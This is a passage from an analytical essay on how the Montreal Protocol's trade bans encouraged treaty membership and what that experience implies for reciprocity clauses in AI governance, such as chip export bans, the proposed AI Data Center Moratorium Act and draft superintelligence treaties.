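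Lundberg and colleagues studied regional trade agreements, which lower trade barriers among their members and are easier to measure. Using a World Bank database of trade agreement provisions, they found 44 agreements with a clause requiring members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. The earliest two, the North American Free Trade Agreement and a common market in eastern and southern Africa, took effect in 1994. The researchers estimated how much each trade agreement, and each ozone clause, raised the chance that a country would ratify one of the four 1990s amendments in a given year if it had not already done so. They left out the 1987 Protocol because most countries had joined it before these clauses existed.

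They used two statistical models. The Cox model compares countries that had not yet ratified by a given year, allowing for income, region and developing-country status. The Poisson model, which they prefer, adds a control for each country, so it relies mainly on changes within each country over time. The table gives the estimated rise in the yearly chance of ratifying.

| Amendment | One more trade agreement (Cox) | One more trade agreement (Poisson) | One more ozone clause (Cox) | One more ozone clause (Poisson) |
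|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 36% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| Copenhagen | 14% | 33% | 34% | 180% |
| Montreal | 5% | 61% | 10% | 112% |
| Beijing | 8% | 48% | 16% | 77% |

Both models link trade agreements in general to faster ratification, although the Cox estimate for the Montreal Amendment is only weakly significant. The results for ozone clauses are much less certain, because they are statistically significant in the Poisson model but not in the Cox model for any of the four amendments. For London, the Cox model estimates a 30 per cent higher chance of ratifying, but the data are compatible with anything from a 25 per cent lower chance to one more than twice as high.

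The Poisson results may be biased because a country leaves the sample once it ratifies. Ratification therefore always falls in a country's last year in the sample, when its running total of trade agreements and clauses is highest. Comparing a country mainly with its own past can then make any rising total look like a cause of ratification. Controls for each calendar year should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all of it.

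Lundberg and colleagues think trade agreements sped up ratification because governments did not want the Protocol's trade ban to spoil the gains from freer trade. If they are right, this is indirect evidence that the ban encouraged countries to join. But a government that is opening its economy may also be more willing to sign treaties in general, and one that has ratified may be a more attractive partner for a trade agreement. The estimates cannot rule out either possibility. A sharper test would check whether the effect was largest in countries that traded heavily in the controlled chemicals.

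The study also tracked countries' CFC consumption for three years before and three years after they signed each of 265 trade agreements. After an agreement without an ozone clause, consumption rose by about 980 tonnes (weighted by damage to ozone) relative to the country's limit under the Protocol. The average country still stayed under its limit, but by less than before. After an agreement with an ozone clause, consumption fell further below the limit. It made no clear difference whether the trade agreement's own dispute procedure could enforce the clause. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that there was little to enforce because most countries were already complying, and that a link to an already binding treaty may have been enough.

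These results compare each country with itself just before it signed, which removes lasting differences between countries. The comparison cannot rule out that a government agreed to the clause because it was already planning deeper cuts. The results are still the closest this literature comes to measuring what a reciprocity clause does once it is in force, but nearly all the countries measured had already joined the underlying treaty.

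### Whether factories moved

The ban's other purpose was to stop CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty. The OECD found very few documented cases of companies relocating plants to escape the controls, and counted this as a success for the measures that encouraged wide membership, including the trade ban.

The reasoning behind the ban was sound, since a company gains little from moving a plant to a non-party if it cannot sell the output back to its old customers. But by the mid-1990s the few remaining non-parties were small, poor or at war, and few companies would have built a chemical plant in them even without a trade ban. The absence of relocation is therefore consistent with the ban having deterred it, and equally consistent with the ban having done nothing because the Fund and the delayed deadlines had brought everyone in. To distinguish these explanations, researchers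 would need a period when the ban was fully in force and many countries attractive to manufacturers were still outside the treaty. There was no such period for the original CFCs. The chemicals added at London come closer to providing one, because many parties to the Protocol had still not ratified that amendment in 1997, but the OECD does not say whether its finding holds for each chemical separately.

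Other rules discouraged new plants abroad. Developed countries could produce 15 per cent more than their normal limits to supply developing parties, which removed one reason to build factories there. Parties could also transfer production quotas to one another so that companies could close small, inefficient plants and concentrate output in large ones. Most rich countries had also agreed to phase out CFCs by 1996, which made a new plant that depended on exports a poor investment almost anywhere.

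Some production did shift, but to countries inside the treaty. DeSombre reports that companies from developed countries set up joint ventures in developing ones to keep making the chemicals, and that some researchers think this raised consumption there above what it would otherwise have been. The countries' different deadlines made these ventures possible, and the trade ban did not apply to them because both countries were parties. For a time the Fund made the problem worse, because a country with more capacity could claim more compensation for closing it. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, and the Fund's governing committee tightened its rules in response. By 1999 China made about 90 per cent of the world's halons, largely because developed countries had stopped.

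The consumption figures in the OECD report give a rough upper limit on how much of the rich countries' cuts could have reappeared elsewhere. Between 1986 and 1994 the United States, the European Community and Japan together cut their annual consumption of CFCs and halons by about 783,000 tonnes, again weighted by ozone damage. Consumption rose by a total of about 59,000 tonnes in eight of the developing countries listed. Even if the restrictions had caused all of that rise, the leakage rate would have been under 8 per cent. Much of the rise surely came from economic growth, as more people in China and India bought refrigerators.

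That ceiling covers only 20 countries and regions, measures use rather than production, and leaves out smuggling. But nearly 90 per cent of the rise was in China, India, South Korea and Mexico, all of which had joined the treaty by 1994. Any leakage went mostly to countries that the trade ban no longer applied to.

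## Why parties were willing to carry out the threat

A trade ban hurts the countries that impose it as well as its target. Exporters lose customers and importers lose suppliers, so a holdout may doubt that the parties will carry out the threat. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation, argues that the ozone parties' threat was believable mainly because of leakage, meaning that continued trade with non-parties would have undone part of what the parties were paying to achieve. His account also explains how a trade ban can bring in almost every country while stopping very little trade.

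### Why treaty punishments are hard to believe

No authority can force a state to join a treaty, so the members have to deter free riders, countries that benefit from others' efforts without contributing. If an environmental treaty has no trade clause, the members can threaten little except to give up their own efforts. Barrett (1997) works out when that threat is credible in *A Theory of International Cooperation*.

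Earlier theory held that any number of governments could enforce cooperation among themselves if they were patient and dealt with each other repeatedly. Barrett adds that governments can renegotiate after a country breaks an agreement, so a threat to punish it is credible only if the others would not all prefer to let it go unpunished. The more countries there are, the more the others collectively lose by abandoning their own cuts to punish one. He concludes that about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation this way only if the total gain from cooperating is small. His model makes the simplifying assumption that all countries are identical.

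Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten equal countries are considering a treaty. Joining leaves a country 4 worse off, even after counting what it gains from its own cuts, and those cuts benefit each of the other nine by 1. If all ten join, each gains 9 from the others, loses 4 and ends up 5 ahead. But a country that stays out while the other nine join gains 9 and loses nothing. Each country therefore does better by staying out, so none joins and all gain nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

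The nine members could threaten to abandon their cuts unless the tenth country joins, but the tenth can safely ignore them. Each of the nine still gains a net 4 (8 − 4) without the tenth country and would lose that gain by carrying out the threat.

### How a trade ban changes the choice

Now suppose that members stop trading with non-members, and that every broken trade link costs the countries on both sides 1. A government deciding whether to join counts the other countries already in, *k*. If it joins, it pays 4 and loses its trade with the countries still outside, so its cost is

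4 + (9 − *k*)

A country that stays out loses its trade with the members, which costs it *k*. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so that benefit does not affect its choice.

| Other countries already in | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Stay out |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | Stay out |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | Join |
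| 9 | 4 | 9 | Join |

A country is better off joining once seven others have joined. If all ten have joined, a country that leaves gains 4 and loses 9, so nobody leaves. If nobody has joined, the first country to join loses 13, so nobody joins. Both outcomes are stable, and every country prefers the one in which all join. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

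When all ten countries have joined, the ban breaks no trade links and harms nobody. It does the most damage when the countries split evenly, because with five in and five out it cuts 25 of the 45 trade links.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a general formula for this tipping point. With *N* countries, a joining cost of *c* and a cost of *g* for each broken link, joining pays once the number of other members exceeds

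(*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*g*)

In the example, the tipping point is 4.5 + 2, or 6.5. Because joining always costs something, the tipping point is more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore stay out. If joining costs more than *g*(*N* − 1), which is 9 here, even a ban by all the other countries would not keep a country in.

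A participation threshold removes the risk of going first. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until seven countries have ratified it. No country then risks being the only one bound, at a cost of 13, and once seven are in, each of the other three does better by joining. A government loses nothing by signing early, since it has no obligations if the treaty never takes effect.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough large consumers had ratified it, and Barrett and Dannenberg interpret that rule as a threshold of this kind. They also cite Wagner's estimates as showing that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction, but ratification dates can't establish that causal link.

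### Whether a party would really stop the trade

The arithmetic so far assumes that parties carry out their threat. Suppose nine of ten countries have joined. Banning trade with the holdout lowers each party's payoff by 1. If they keep trading, some of the production they gave up will leak to the holdout. If that leakage would lower each party's payoff by 1.5, the ban leaves each of them 0.5 better off than continued trade, so the holdout should expect it. If the leakage would lower it by only 0.5, the ban leaves each of them 0.5 worse off and the threat is not credible.

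Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that leakage, usually an argument against regulating first, also gives the countries that regulate a reason to punish those that do not. In a 2016 model of his, summarised in a set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), leakage shrinks the benefit of every member's cuts unless members ban trade with non-members. A ban stops the leakage, but each member gives up its gains from trade with every country outside.

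The parties also have to act together. In the example, each party's own trade causes about a ninth of the leakage. A party that stopped trading alone would lose 1 and spare itself only about 0.17 (1.5 ÷ 9), so it would rather leave the ban to the other eight. Every party can therefore be tempted to cheat even when a ban benefits the group. The Protocol dealt with this by making the import ban binding on every party, with no right to opt out.

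Other circumstances made the ozone ban easier to carry out. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*), so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. According to DeSombre, American producers preferred international limits to the stricter domestic ones they otherwise expected, because international limits would also bind their competitors. Governments that enforced the ban therefore had support from the industry most likely to oppose it.

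The trade bans came into force, but they blocked little trade once every country with a large CFC industry had joined. Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough, which is roughly true of the bans' effect.

This also means the parties had few chances to show that they would accept real losses to enforce the ban. Barrett cites one case, in which Russia, already a party, signalled that it would not meet its obligations. The other parties implied that they would restrict its trade, and he reports that this worked. He argues that it is easier to make members keep their promises than to recruit outsiders, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member. A penalty strong enough to keep countries in a treaty should also be strong enough to make them comply.

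The parties did drop one part of the threat, the possible ban on products made with the chemicals, but by then it may already have helped bring in South Korea. The drafter of a later treaty could not count on a similar threat working, because holdouts now know that the parties dropped this one.

Under an AI reciprocity clause, a party would weigh what it loses by withholding something against what it would suffer if the holdout had it. A party that stops selling AI chips to a holdout loses revenue, but it also denies the holdout compute for the unrestricted models the party fears. If it fears them enough, its threat is believable. Refusing to buy the holdout's shoes or furniture would also leave the party worse off but would barely slow the holdout's AI developers, so the holdout could reasonably expect the parties to relent.

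A believable threat can still fail if the holdout would lose more by joining than from the trade ban. A government that expects frontier models to decide its military or economic standing may well think joining is the greater loss.

### What students did when they faced the choice

The theory allows both outcomes but cannot predict which one people will reach. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, a behavioural and environmental economist at the University of Kassel, studied this with 600 students at two German universities and published the work as *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022). The students played 25 rounds in groups of five. In each round, each student handed in a red or a black card and earned tokens worth four cents each. A red card stood for contributing to a global public good, though the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

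The groups first played five rounds of an unlinked game. A black card always earned 3 tokens more than a red one, but everyone did better if all played red. Before each later block of five rounds, the groups voted on whether to switch to a linked game, in which players gained from trade only with those who had handed in the same colour.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran versions of the game with high and low gains from trade. In the high version, a player earned 22 tokens if all five played red and 13 if only that player chose black. Red earned more than black if at least three of the other four players chose red. In the low version, the earnings were 14 and 13, and red earned more only if all four of the others chose it.

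The experiment also varied how a group could adopt the linked game. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote moved the whole group into it, and everyone could then play either card. Under the multilateral rule, the group needed three votes in the high version and four in the low one, and those who had voted for the linked game had to play red for the next five rounds. The multilateral rule works like a treaty that binds the countries that ratified it once enough of them have done so.

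| Rule and gains from trade | Groups choosing the linked game, first vote | Groups choosing it, last vote | Red cards in linked groups, last block | Red cards in unlinked groups, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

Under the unilateral rule, groups tried the linked game early but often failed to coordinate, especially when trade was worth little. In the low version, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded, and the linked groups' average earnings were not statistically significantly higher than those of the unlinked groups. In 15 of the 18 cases where groups failed to coordinate, they kept failing or gave up on the linked game.

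Groups under the multilateral rule started more slowly but nearly always succeeded once they adopted the linked game. They earned more on average than the unilateral groups when the gains from trade were low, and about the same when the gains were high. Another treatment required a majority vote but left everyone free to play black afterwards. It did no better than the unilateral rule, so the commitment to play red seems to have mattered more than the vote.

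Groups chose which game to play, and the more cooperative ones may have chosen the linked game, so the comparison between linked and unlinked groups is weaker than it appears. The comparison between voting rules is more reliable because the experimenters assigned them. But the experiment built the loss of trade into the payoffs, so no player had to decide whether to carry out a punishment that would also hurt them. The experiment provides good evidence on how to get countries over the tipping point, but almost none on whether they would stop trading with a holdout.

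Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes an earlier game in which Barrett and Dannenberg studied an agreement without trade penalties. The game imitated the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments set their own climate targets and review each other's progress. Players put poker chips into a common pot to avert a "catastrophe", without knowing exactly how many chips they needed. Players who had to announce and review pledges set higher goals and promised more than players without the review, but they contributed barely more.

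### Why the threat is weaker for climate change

Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would work as well against climate change, though his own theory shows they can be effective. Almost every product causes greenhouse gas emissions. To stop leakage, governments would have to tax imports according to the emissions from making them. Barrett notes that these emissions can differ widely even between identical products from the same country, depending for example on how the factory's electricity was generated. The ozone treaty could succeed without banning products made with CFCs, but a climate treaty that ignored how goods were made would miss most of the leakage.

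Governments could avoid these calculations by restricting trade broadly, just to put pressure on holdouts. Such restrictions would have to be severe to work, but more severe restrictions usually cost more for the countries that impose them, which makes the threat harder to believe.

Barrett also questions whether such a measure would be legitimate, since somebody would have to decide what each country should do about its emissions and how heavily to punish it for falling short. A country that thought the agreement unfair might retaliate and start a trade war. He notes that many governments were angry when Britain took climate change to the UN Security Council, where they had no seat. He thinks the ozone parties avoided much of this problem by paying developing countries' costs, which made it fairer to threaten them.

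Treaty penalties that don't restrict trade have weaknesses too. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next cap needed that country's consent, so the country could ask for a more generous one.

The economist William Nordhaus, who is more optimistic, has proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put a tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, some combinations of tax and tariff lead every country to join. Barrett and Dannenberg object that he assumes non-members have agreed in advance not to retaliate, a promise they would have little reason to keep. The assumption makes a large difference in the ten-country example. If the penalty cost members nothing, joining would cost 4 however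 many others had joined, and it would be worthwhile once five others had joined instead of seven.

Other critics think the argument about free riders misses the main obstacle. Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told Inside Climate News that the fossil fuel industry's hold on politics is the "first order problem". If she is right, a trade penalty aimed at governments will do little until that hold weakens, though it might give domestic exporters a reason to oppose the fuel companies. Nathaniel Keohane, who heads a climate research organisation, thought it was too early to give up on the Paris Agreement. Diann Black-Layne, the lead climate negotiator for an alliance of small island states, disagreed with those who fear trade measures, saying that blocking imports of goods and services would force a rapid transition.

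Barrett proposes keeping the Paris Agreement and adding smaller treaties for particular gases or industries, each with whatever enforcement suits it. His example is the Kigali Amendment, which covers one family of industrial gases. An equivalent AI treaty would attach trade measures to a narrow set of rules for frontier models and leave out wider disagreements that the parties would not restrict trade to settle.

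### How far the ozone treaty generalises

DeSombre calls the ozone treaty's experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". She thinks some of its success came from good design, which other negotiators could copy. Governments began with a framework convention that committed them to little, then added limits as the evidence improved. They also agreed that two thirds of the parties could tighten existing limits for everyone, including those that voted against the change, without a new round of ratification.

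This last rule also strengthened the trade ban. A party that disliked a faster phase-out had to accept it or withdraw from the Protocol and become a non-party subject to the ban. By contrast, a party could reject an amendment that added new chemicals and keep its trading rights for a while.

The rest of DeSombre's argument is about conditions that other problems may lack. She expected uncertainty about comparable issues to be harder for researchers to resolve than uncertainty about CFCs. CFCs were specific, man-made chemicals with a limited range of uses, and their main producers developed the substitutes. She also feared that the treaty had set an expensive precedent, because developing countries might now wait for somebody to pay for action that they would otherwise have taken anyway.

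In 2000 she thought that the large developing producers might still refuse to give up the chemicals, or demand ever more money to do so. Permitted production of CFCs and halons ended worldwide in 2010, which resolved the more serious concern, that these producers would refuse.

Some of the favourable conditions did not exist until governments had agreed the treaty. DeSombre rejects the common belief that substitutes were ready in 1987. She reports that DuPont stopped looking for them at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the Protocol until the day it was signed and believed it had blocked the treaty. At an event he held in Montreal just before the signing, companies had almost no alternatives to present. Once the treaty existed, they found they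 had more than they had expected.

A reciprocity clause for AI could likewise change what companies want. A developer that has already paid to meet its own country's rules would gain if the clause kept unregulated rivals out of its market, and might press its government to enforce it. Chip makers would have no reason to do so, because they would lose customers. CFC producers could make up for lost sales by selling substitutes, but a chip maker shut out of a large market has no obvious replacement to sell there.

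## Choosing what to withhold: chips, computing services, models or products made with AI

The drafters of an AI reciprocity clause must first decide which trade to stop. The negotiators of 1987 had an easy choice, because the chemical that damaged the ozone layer was itself the product being traded. Refusing to trade it with countries outside the treaty cost them money, limited the damage and gave customs officers something to look for. With AI, those effects are harder to get from a single ban. A dangerous model is a file that its owner may never send abroad, while the chips that do cross borders are harmless until somebody runs a model on them.

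### The ozone treaty's categories applied to AI

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol had separate rules for the chemicals, products containing them, products made with them, and the technology for producing them. The AI counterpart of the chemicals is the frontier model, or more exactly its weights, the numbers that training produces. Chips correspond to the production technology, because developers use them to make models. So do the machines that make chips and the data centres that rent out computing time.

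| Object | Closest category in the ozone treaty | What a customs officer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The substance | Nothing, if the owner sends the file over a network |
| Access to a model over the internet | The substance | Nothing, though the provider has records of its customers |
| Devices and software with a model inside | Products containing the substance | The device, but not which model it runs |
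| Goods that a company designed or tested with AI | Made-with products | The goods, with no trace of the model |
| AI chips and servers | Technology to produce it | The hardware and, from its markings and papers, its type |
| Chipmaking machines | Technology to produce it | Large, specialised machines from a few makers |
| Rented compute | Technology to produce it | Nothing, though the data centre has records of its customers |

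The match is imperfect for chips because a frontier model needs them every time somebody uses it, while a refrigerator runs without the factory that made its CFCs. Withholding chips therefore limits how much a holdout can use its models as well as how fast it can train new ones.

The ozone treaty was stricter about the chemicals than about the technology, but most proposals for AI start with the hardware. India, China and South Korea could make CFCs themselves, so withholding the know-how would have achieved little, whereas very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The hardware is also the easiest thing to find. According to If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, inspectors can tell today's AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

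### The Moratorium Act and the buyer's purpose

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. Most of the bill concerns the United States. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require federal review of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and limit data centres' effects on electricity bills, the climate and nearby communities.

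From the day the bill became law, its reciprocity clause (Section 4) would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws comparable to America's. Congress has not yet passed the American laws that would be used for comparison, so at first the ban could cover almost every country.

The bill defines the hardware as semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product containing integrated circuits. That would include a modern washing machine, so section 4 limits the ban to hardware for use in an AI data centre, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere. The ban also covers re-exports from third countries and transfers between buyers inside a country that lacks the laws.

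A customs officer can identify a network switch but cannot see how its buyer will use it, so the Commerce Department would have to rely on what buyers declare, where the goods are going and, for large orders, checks after delivery. The definition in section 3 of the bill would help. It counts a site as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high power per server rack or liquid cooling, whatever its owner says it is for. But the bill limits that definition to section 3, leaving the term undefined in the export ban.

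The bill would not restrict rented compute, access to American models or any imports. It would not cover chipmaking machines either, because they are used in chip factories rather than data centres, although other export rules may cover them. The ozone treaty began by banning imports from non-parties, whereas the American bill's sponsors want to use other countries' need for American chips as leverage. Their clause would not help a regulated American developer that loses customers at home to an unregulated foreign one.

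The bill has not advanced far. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day of the announcement, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and two House committees now have it. Dharna Noor wrote in the Guardian's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the bill was highly unlikely to pass the Senate.

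### The draft superintelligence treaty and the supply of chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Its draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the book's website. Parties would ban the largest training runs, and they would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that a new international agency monitors. No party could sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment unless the agency authorised and tracked the sale. How readily it would do so depends on the goods and the buyer:

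| Goods | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Judged case by case | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse sales by default but can still approve one. That is looser than the ozone treaty's ban, which exempted only complying non-parties. But the website's commentary describes the same article as allowing sales to parties and not to non-parties. A drafter would have to specify whether the article sets a presumption or a ban, because every country that stayed out would test the exceptions.

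Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment than chips, even between parties, because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The website raises the concern that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Before approving a sale of equipment, the agency would therefore assess the risk that the buyer will divert it or withdraw from the treaty.

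The draft lets companies in non-party countries rent chips in a party's data centre, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for a prohibited training run. The commentary suggests that parties could, if necessary, also stop non-parties from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Allowing rentals weakens the incentive to join, but it also gives hospitals and businesses in non-party countries a reason to do their computing where inspectors can see it.

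The trade article does not restrict imports from non-parties, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team says in a post on the forum LessWrong that parties could ban AI services developed outside the agreement. The ban is meant to address the first-mover problem, in which firms that fear being undercut by unregulated foreign rivals lobby their governments not to join.

Trade restrictions are the mildest penalty in MIRI's draft treaty. If there were credible evidence that a state, whether a party or not, was trying to develop superintelligence, parties could move from sanctions to sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips or, as a last resort, destroying its hardware by military force. The Montreal Protocol had no comparable penalties. A government deciding whether to stay out of MIRI's treaty would have to weigh the risk of attack as well as the loss of chips, so if it joined, nobody could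 attribute its decision to the trade clause alone.

Another proposal for a ban on chip exports ties it to a country's conduct. The Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) and modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop parties from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a shared export rule of this kind is hard to protect against a supplier that later decides to abandon it.

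### The certification proposal and goods made with AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose the most ambitious trade restriction in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, as having adequate rules for civilian AI and the capacity to enforce them. States would then prohibit imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries.

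The reach of this ban depends on which of its wordings a drafter adopts. In one passage, states would admit only "relevant AI products" whose whole supply chain runs through certified countries, which suggests chatbots and similar services. In another, any AI involved in developing a product must have been trained in a certified country. A car built in a certified country would fail that test if its maker had used an uncertified model to design a brake, even if the finished car contained no AI. This second version bans products made with uncertified AI, and the ozone parties rejected a ban of that kind in 1993 because detection was too difficult.

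Trager and colleagues suggest certification in place of detection. Their examples include the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber at each stage from forest to shop, and new standards for recording where digital files come from. The timber scheme works partly because certified wood can sell for more, which gives sellers a reason to prove its origin. An engineer who consults an uncertified model has no such reason to record it, and the advice, unlike timber, is not a physical good that inspectors can count. Aviation is their closest precedent to a working trade ban. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, and planes have to land where officials can stop them.

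Export controls are an optional addition. Participating states could refuse to send AI inputs, models or products to uncertified countries, and could agree not to supply buyers that another participant has refused. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack make the import ban one of the standards for certification and say that a ban on exporting inputs such as chips could be another.

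As the last section described, each party is tempted to leave the cost of a ban to the others. Making enforcement a condition of certification addresses this, because a government that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate and face the same restrictions. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stricter version would take more political will from its founders to launch, and that it could unravel if one or more large markets left.

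No international body of this kind existed when MIRI's supporters published their draft treaty, which would have parties create one. Later proposals have focused more on exports. One exception is a plan, summarised by the LessWrong user eva b, for middle powers to act without waiting for the United States or China. It combines export controls on AI hardware and software with restrictions on importing AI services from non-members, then escalates to embargoes and economic isolation. The plan cites the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties as precedents for its trade rules. A talk on a superintelligence treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, does mention the ozone treaty, but as an example of governments banning a harmful product. The resemblance between these trade clauses and Article 4 seems to come more from a shared problem than from borrowing.

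### One holdout under four clauses

A hypothetical example, with invented figures, shows how much the choice of what to withhold matters. A country that has stayed out of an AI agreement owns 20,000 AI chips and has no factory to make more. Its leading developer wants to train a model that would use 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, so it plans to buy another 80,000. Other local companies subscribe to models from developers in party countries. The country also sells the parties $30 billion of machinery and software a year, much of it designed with the help of AI.

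**A ban on selling chips.** If the developer can use only the chips already in the country, and they work as efficiently as a larger cluster would, its training run will take 500 days. Some chips will wear out, say a quarter each year, but training methods will also improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI team's full proposal, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

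| When the run starts | Chip-days needed | Working chips | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 million | 20,000 | 500 days |
| After one year | 3.3 million | 15,000 | 222 days |
| After two years | 1.1 million | 11,250 | 99 days |

After two years, the holdout could train the same model in the 100 days it had first planned, with about a ninth of the chips. The ban would have delayed the model by more than a year but not prevented it. The holdout would still be behind, because the parties' developers could do far more with their larger stocks of chips, but their lead would be of little help if the original model was dangerous in itself. The calculation assumes that the holdout learns the better methods from foreign publications or its own research. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict such research as well as chips, though they accept that this would be controversial.

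**A ban on renting compute.** Even that delay disappears if the developer can rent the missing 80,000 chips in a party's data centre and finish training there in 100 days. A chip clause alone would then cost the chip makers their sales without delaying the holdout's training. Parties could stop all rentals to the holdout, which would send the developer back to its own chips or to data centres in other non-parties. But the developer might still rent through a company registered in a party country, and the holdout's hospitals would lose the computing they use to read scans. Alternatively, parties could allow rentals but require data centres to identify and report large training runs. Trager and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind for operators with more than about 1,000 chips. The developer's run would stop while the hospitals' work continued, provided that operators could tell the two apart.

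**A ban on access to models.** If developers in the party countries stop serving the holdout, its programmers and researchers immediately lose their best tools. The local developer can still go ahead with its training run, but it can no longer learn from the answers of its rivals' models. Companies in the holdout can still use any model with published weights, and some will reach the others through resellers abroad. The ban would also help the local developer by removing its strongest competitors from its home market.

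Parties could instead refuse to buy AI services from the holdout. That would cost its developer foreign revenue and protect the parties' own developers from being undercut. Payment companies and large business customers would probably comply, but individuals could still connect over the internet. The model would still exist, and the ban would not stop anyone from using it to break into the parties' computer networks.

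**A ban on goods made with AI** would put the holdout's full $30 billion of exports at risk, much as the threatened ban on products made with CFCs once put South Korea's electronics exports at risk. It would therefore give the holdout's exporters the strongest reason to press their government to join. But nothing in a finished machine shows which AI model its engineers consulted. Parties could require importers to hold a signed statement from the supplier and punish false statements. Large manufacturers that depended on the parties' markets would probably keep honest records, but a small software firm could lie at little risk.

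An honest exporter could easily comply by using a party country's model for anything it sells to parties, but not if the parties have also cut off access to their models. The two bans therefore work against each other, and a drafter who wants the pressure to come from restricting products made with AI should keep certified models on sale to the holdout.

The most effective clauses against the training run itself would combine a ban on exporting chips to non-parties with supervised rental of computing power. The ban would also cover chipmaking equipment, to stop non-parties from making their own chips. Customs officers would need to do little more than identify hardware, and data centres could handle most of the remaining enforcement. These clauses would do much less to protect regulated developers in party countries from cheap foreign services. If that is the main worry, the parties need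 some restriction on imports, and AI services are a more practical target than every product that a foreign model may have helped to design.

### Whether such a bill would favour China

The sponsors of the Moratorium Act present its export ban as a way to slow everyone down. Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the ban would stop a global race to be the first country to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. The announcement quotes industry leaders who said they would restrain themselves if others did. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said something similar in February.

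John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, dismissed the bill as "China First" on the day it was announced, according to the newsletter Wyde. The argument behind the slogan is that American companies would have to stop expanding their data centres immediately, while Chinese companies could carry on building.

An estimate by Scher and colleagues, who want a far stricter halt than this one, supports the concern. They estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They admit that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, but accept this because they think the race is more dangerous. For this reason, their plan starts with the United States and China joining together, and the trade restrictions apply to countries that stay out after that.

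The six-month estimate assumes that American developers stop advancing altogether, but the Moratorium Act would let them keep training models on the chips they already have, so their lead would shrink more slowly at first. The export ban would also hinder Chinese developers, since Noor names China among the countries that would lose access to American hardware. The effect there would be smaller than the headline suggests, because the United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China.

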